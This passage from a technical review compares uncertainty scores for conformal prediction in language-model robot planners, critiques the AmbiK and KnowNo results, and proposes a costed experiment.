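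A second cause may be that the list of options sometimes lacked the right action. The planners in AmbiK chose among four generated actions, without KnowNo's "an option not listed here". *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that, for sampled answers, coverage cannot exceed the share of cases in which the model wrote the right answer. If the right action was missing in 20 or more of the 100 calibration scenes, and the code gave those scenes a confidence of zero, q̂ would be exactly 1, and the correct response would be to ask for help every time.

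The results for Binary and No Help suggest that the intent coverage measure was also faulty. Both methods used the same prompt to get a single action, and neither ever asked for help, so their intent coverage should be about the same. But with GPT-4 on clear tasks, Binary scored 0.69 and No Help scored 0.00. LAP with GPT-3.5 scored 0.02 on clear tasks in the main results but 0.41 in a separate test of how much of the plan to include in the prompt.

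Ivanova and colleagues attribute the low help rates to overconfidence in the GPT models, which give the top option a much higher score than the others. In a working conformal planner, overconfidence in wrong actions raises the help rate because it lowers the cut-off.

### The rerun on KnowNo's tasks

Ivanova and colleagues also ran the methods on the 300 kitchen tasks from the KnowNo experiments, using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

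| Method | Help rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 85% | 79% |
| LAP | 31% | 17% |
| LofreeCP | 27% | 14% |
| Binary | 99% | not reported |
| No Help | 0% | not reported |

KnowNo came close to its target and to the original GPT-3.5 result of 87% success at an 86% help rate. The three methods cannot be compared at equal success, although the letter probability appears to beat both alternatives by a wide margin, which would reverse the conclusion about logits. Calibration at 80% gives about 80% coverage for any score, so success rates of 17% and 14% point to a fault in the calibration or the measurement. A bad score would raise the help rate instead.

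The LAP result also conflicts with Mullen and Manocha's original experiments, where LAP needed less help than KnowNo on KnowNo's kitchen tasks, even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the rerun. Ivanova and colleagues consider the two results impossible to compare because they believe Mullen and Manocha used only the simpler tabletop tasks, but the original experiments included both.

AmbiK's tasks are therefore useful, but its results are weak evidence for or against any of the scores. A developer could reuse the paired tasks, add an unlisted option and label each generated action as right or wrong by hand.

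### Where comparisons on exam questions disagree

Outside robotics, two studies compared the entropy of letter probabilities with the entropy of sampled answers and reached opposite results. Yang and Liu found the entropy of sampled answers slightly better on three of four question sets. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found that the entropy of letter probabilities had a higher AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.002 to 0.092.

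Both studies tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same two sets of medical questions, which helps to locate the disagreement.

| Questions | Study | Sampled answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Yang and Liu | 0.646 | 0.626 |
| MedMCQA | *Correctness Coverage Evaluation* | 0.642 | 0.693 |
| MedQA | Yang and Liu | 0.565 | 0.567 |
| MedQA | *Correctness Coverage Evaluation* | 0.569 | 0.661 |

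The two studies' figures for sampled answers agree to within 0.005, but their figures for the probabilities differ by 0.07 and 0.09. The studies probably extracted the probabilities differently or used different rules to mark answers right or wrong. So how letter probabilities are extracted can matter more than the choice between using probabilities and counting sampled answers. Neither comparison shows which score gives smaller prediction sets.

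Stated confidence may perform worst at strict settings. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared it with token probabilities in models that detect unsafe text and false statements. When the detectors were limited to false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, those using stated confidence caught on average 15.5% of the unsafe texts and false statements with reasoning on, and 10% with it off. Token probabilities did better. A planner with a strict cut-off faces a similar problem, because its help rate depends on how the score orders the few most doubtful cases.

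### A review of 106 papers

Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on conformal prediction for language models up to early 2026. When they pooled published results on common benchmarks, methods that work from text alone had smaller prediction sets on average than methods that use logits, and their coverage was closer to the target. The gap was larger for open-ended answers than for multiple choice. The reviewers had expected the methods that use logits to do better.

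The pooled result is hard to attribute to the scores because, as Ashby and colleagues warn, the studies differ in their models, data splits, temperatures and calibration sizes. Coverage error is also a poor way to compare scores, since calibration brings coverage near the target for all of them. Coverage usually misses the target because of small calibration sets, ties, missing answers or test questions from a different source, and the review's benchmarks include cases where the source differs.

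Some methods also achieve quite different coverage at the same target. On MMLU with a 90% target, SConU had the second-smallest sets even though its coverage was 9.5 points above the target. At equal coverage, its sets would be even smaller.

COPU, another method in the review, had the smallest sets on TriviaQA at the same target. It adds the right answer to the list whenever the model didn't generate it, then scores the list with token probabilities. A robot can't add the right answer, because it doesn't know what it is.

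Ashby and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage of text-only methods. First, logits are badly calibrated, especially in chat models. Bad calibration alone does not fully explain the advantage, because a conformal planner uses only the order of the scores. Second, repeated answers capture meaning better than token probabilities do. This reason is more convincing for open-ended answers, where a sentence's wording and length distort its probability, but it gives little reason to prefer counting when the model only picks a letter.

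The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Only 19% of the models in the 106 papers were closed, and none came from Anthropic. The 14 datasets in the review's performance comparison include no robot tasks.

### The size of the effect in planners

Three of the planner experiments compare scores using the same model, at equal success or equal targets. Replacing sentence probabilities with letter probabilities lowered the help rate by 13 to 21 percentage points, adding worked explanations lowered it by 11.5 points, and adding a feasibility term lowered it by 21 points. The robot still asked for help in at least 40% of the kitchen scenes. The worked explanations also changed the list of candidate actions, so that comparison isolates the effect of the score least well of the three.

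All three use only scores that need token probabilities. Yin and colleagues compared stated confidence with letter probabilities in planners, but without conformal calibration. The AmbiK results are the only conformal comparison of sampling frequency with letter probabilities on robot instructions, and their thresholds and help rates conflict. No published experiment appears to measure how many more questions a robot would ask if its planner lost access to token probabilities.

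A developer could measure this with 400 labelled scenes and a model that returns logprobs.

1. Have the model write one list of actions per scene, with an option for "not listed", and mark the right action.
2. Collect the letter probabilities in one call, a stated percentage for every option in a second, and 20 repeated answers in 20 more.
3. Divide the scenes into 200 for calibration and 200 for testing, 100 times at random, using the same divisions for all three scores.
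4. For each score, record coverage, the help rate and the number of sets of each size, with empty sets counted separately.
5. Break ties at random, with one number per scene, so that all three scores reach the same coverage on average.

This takes 9,200 calls, which would cost about $320 at the estimated 3.5 cents per call for GPT-6 Astra, including $280 for the repeated answers. GPT-6 Astra does not return logprobs, so the developer would have to use another model, and the results might not carry over to a planner that reasons before it answers.
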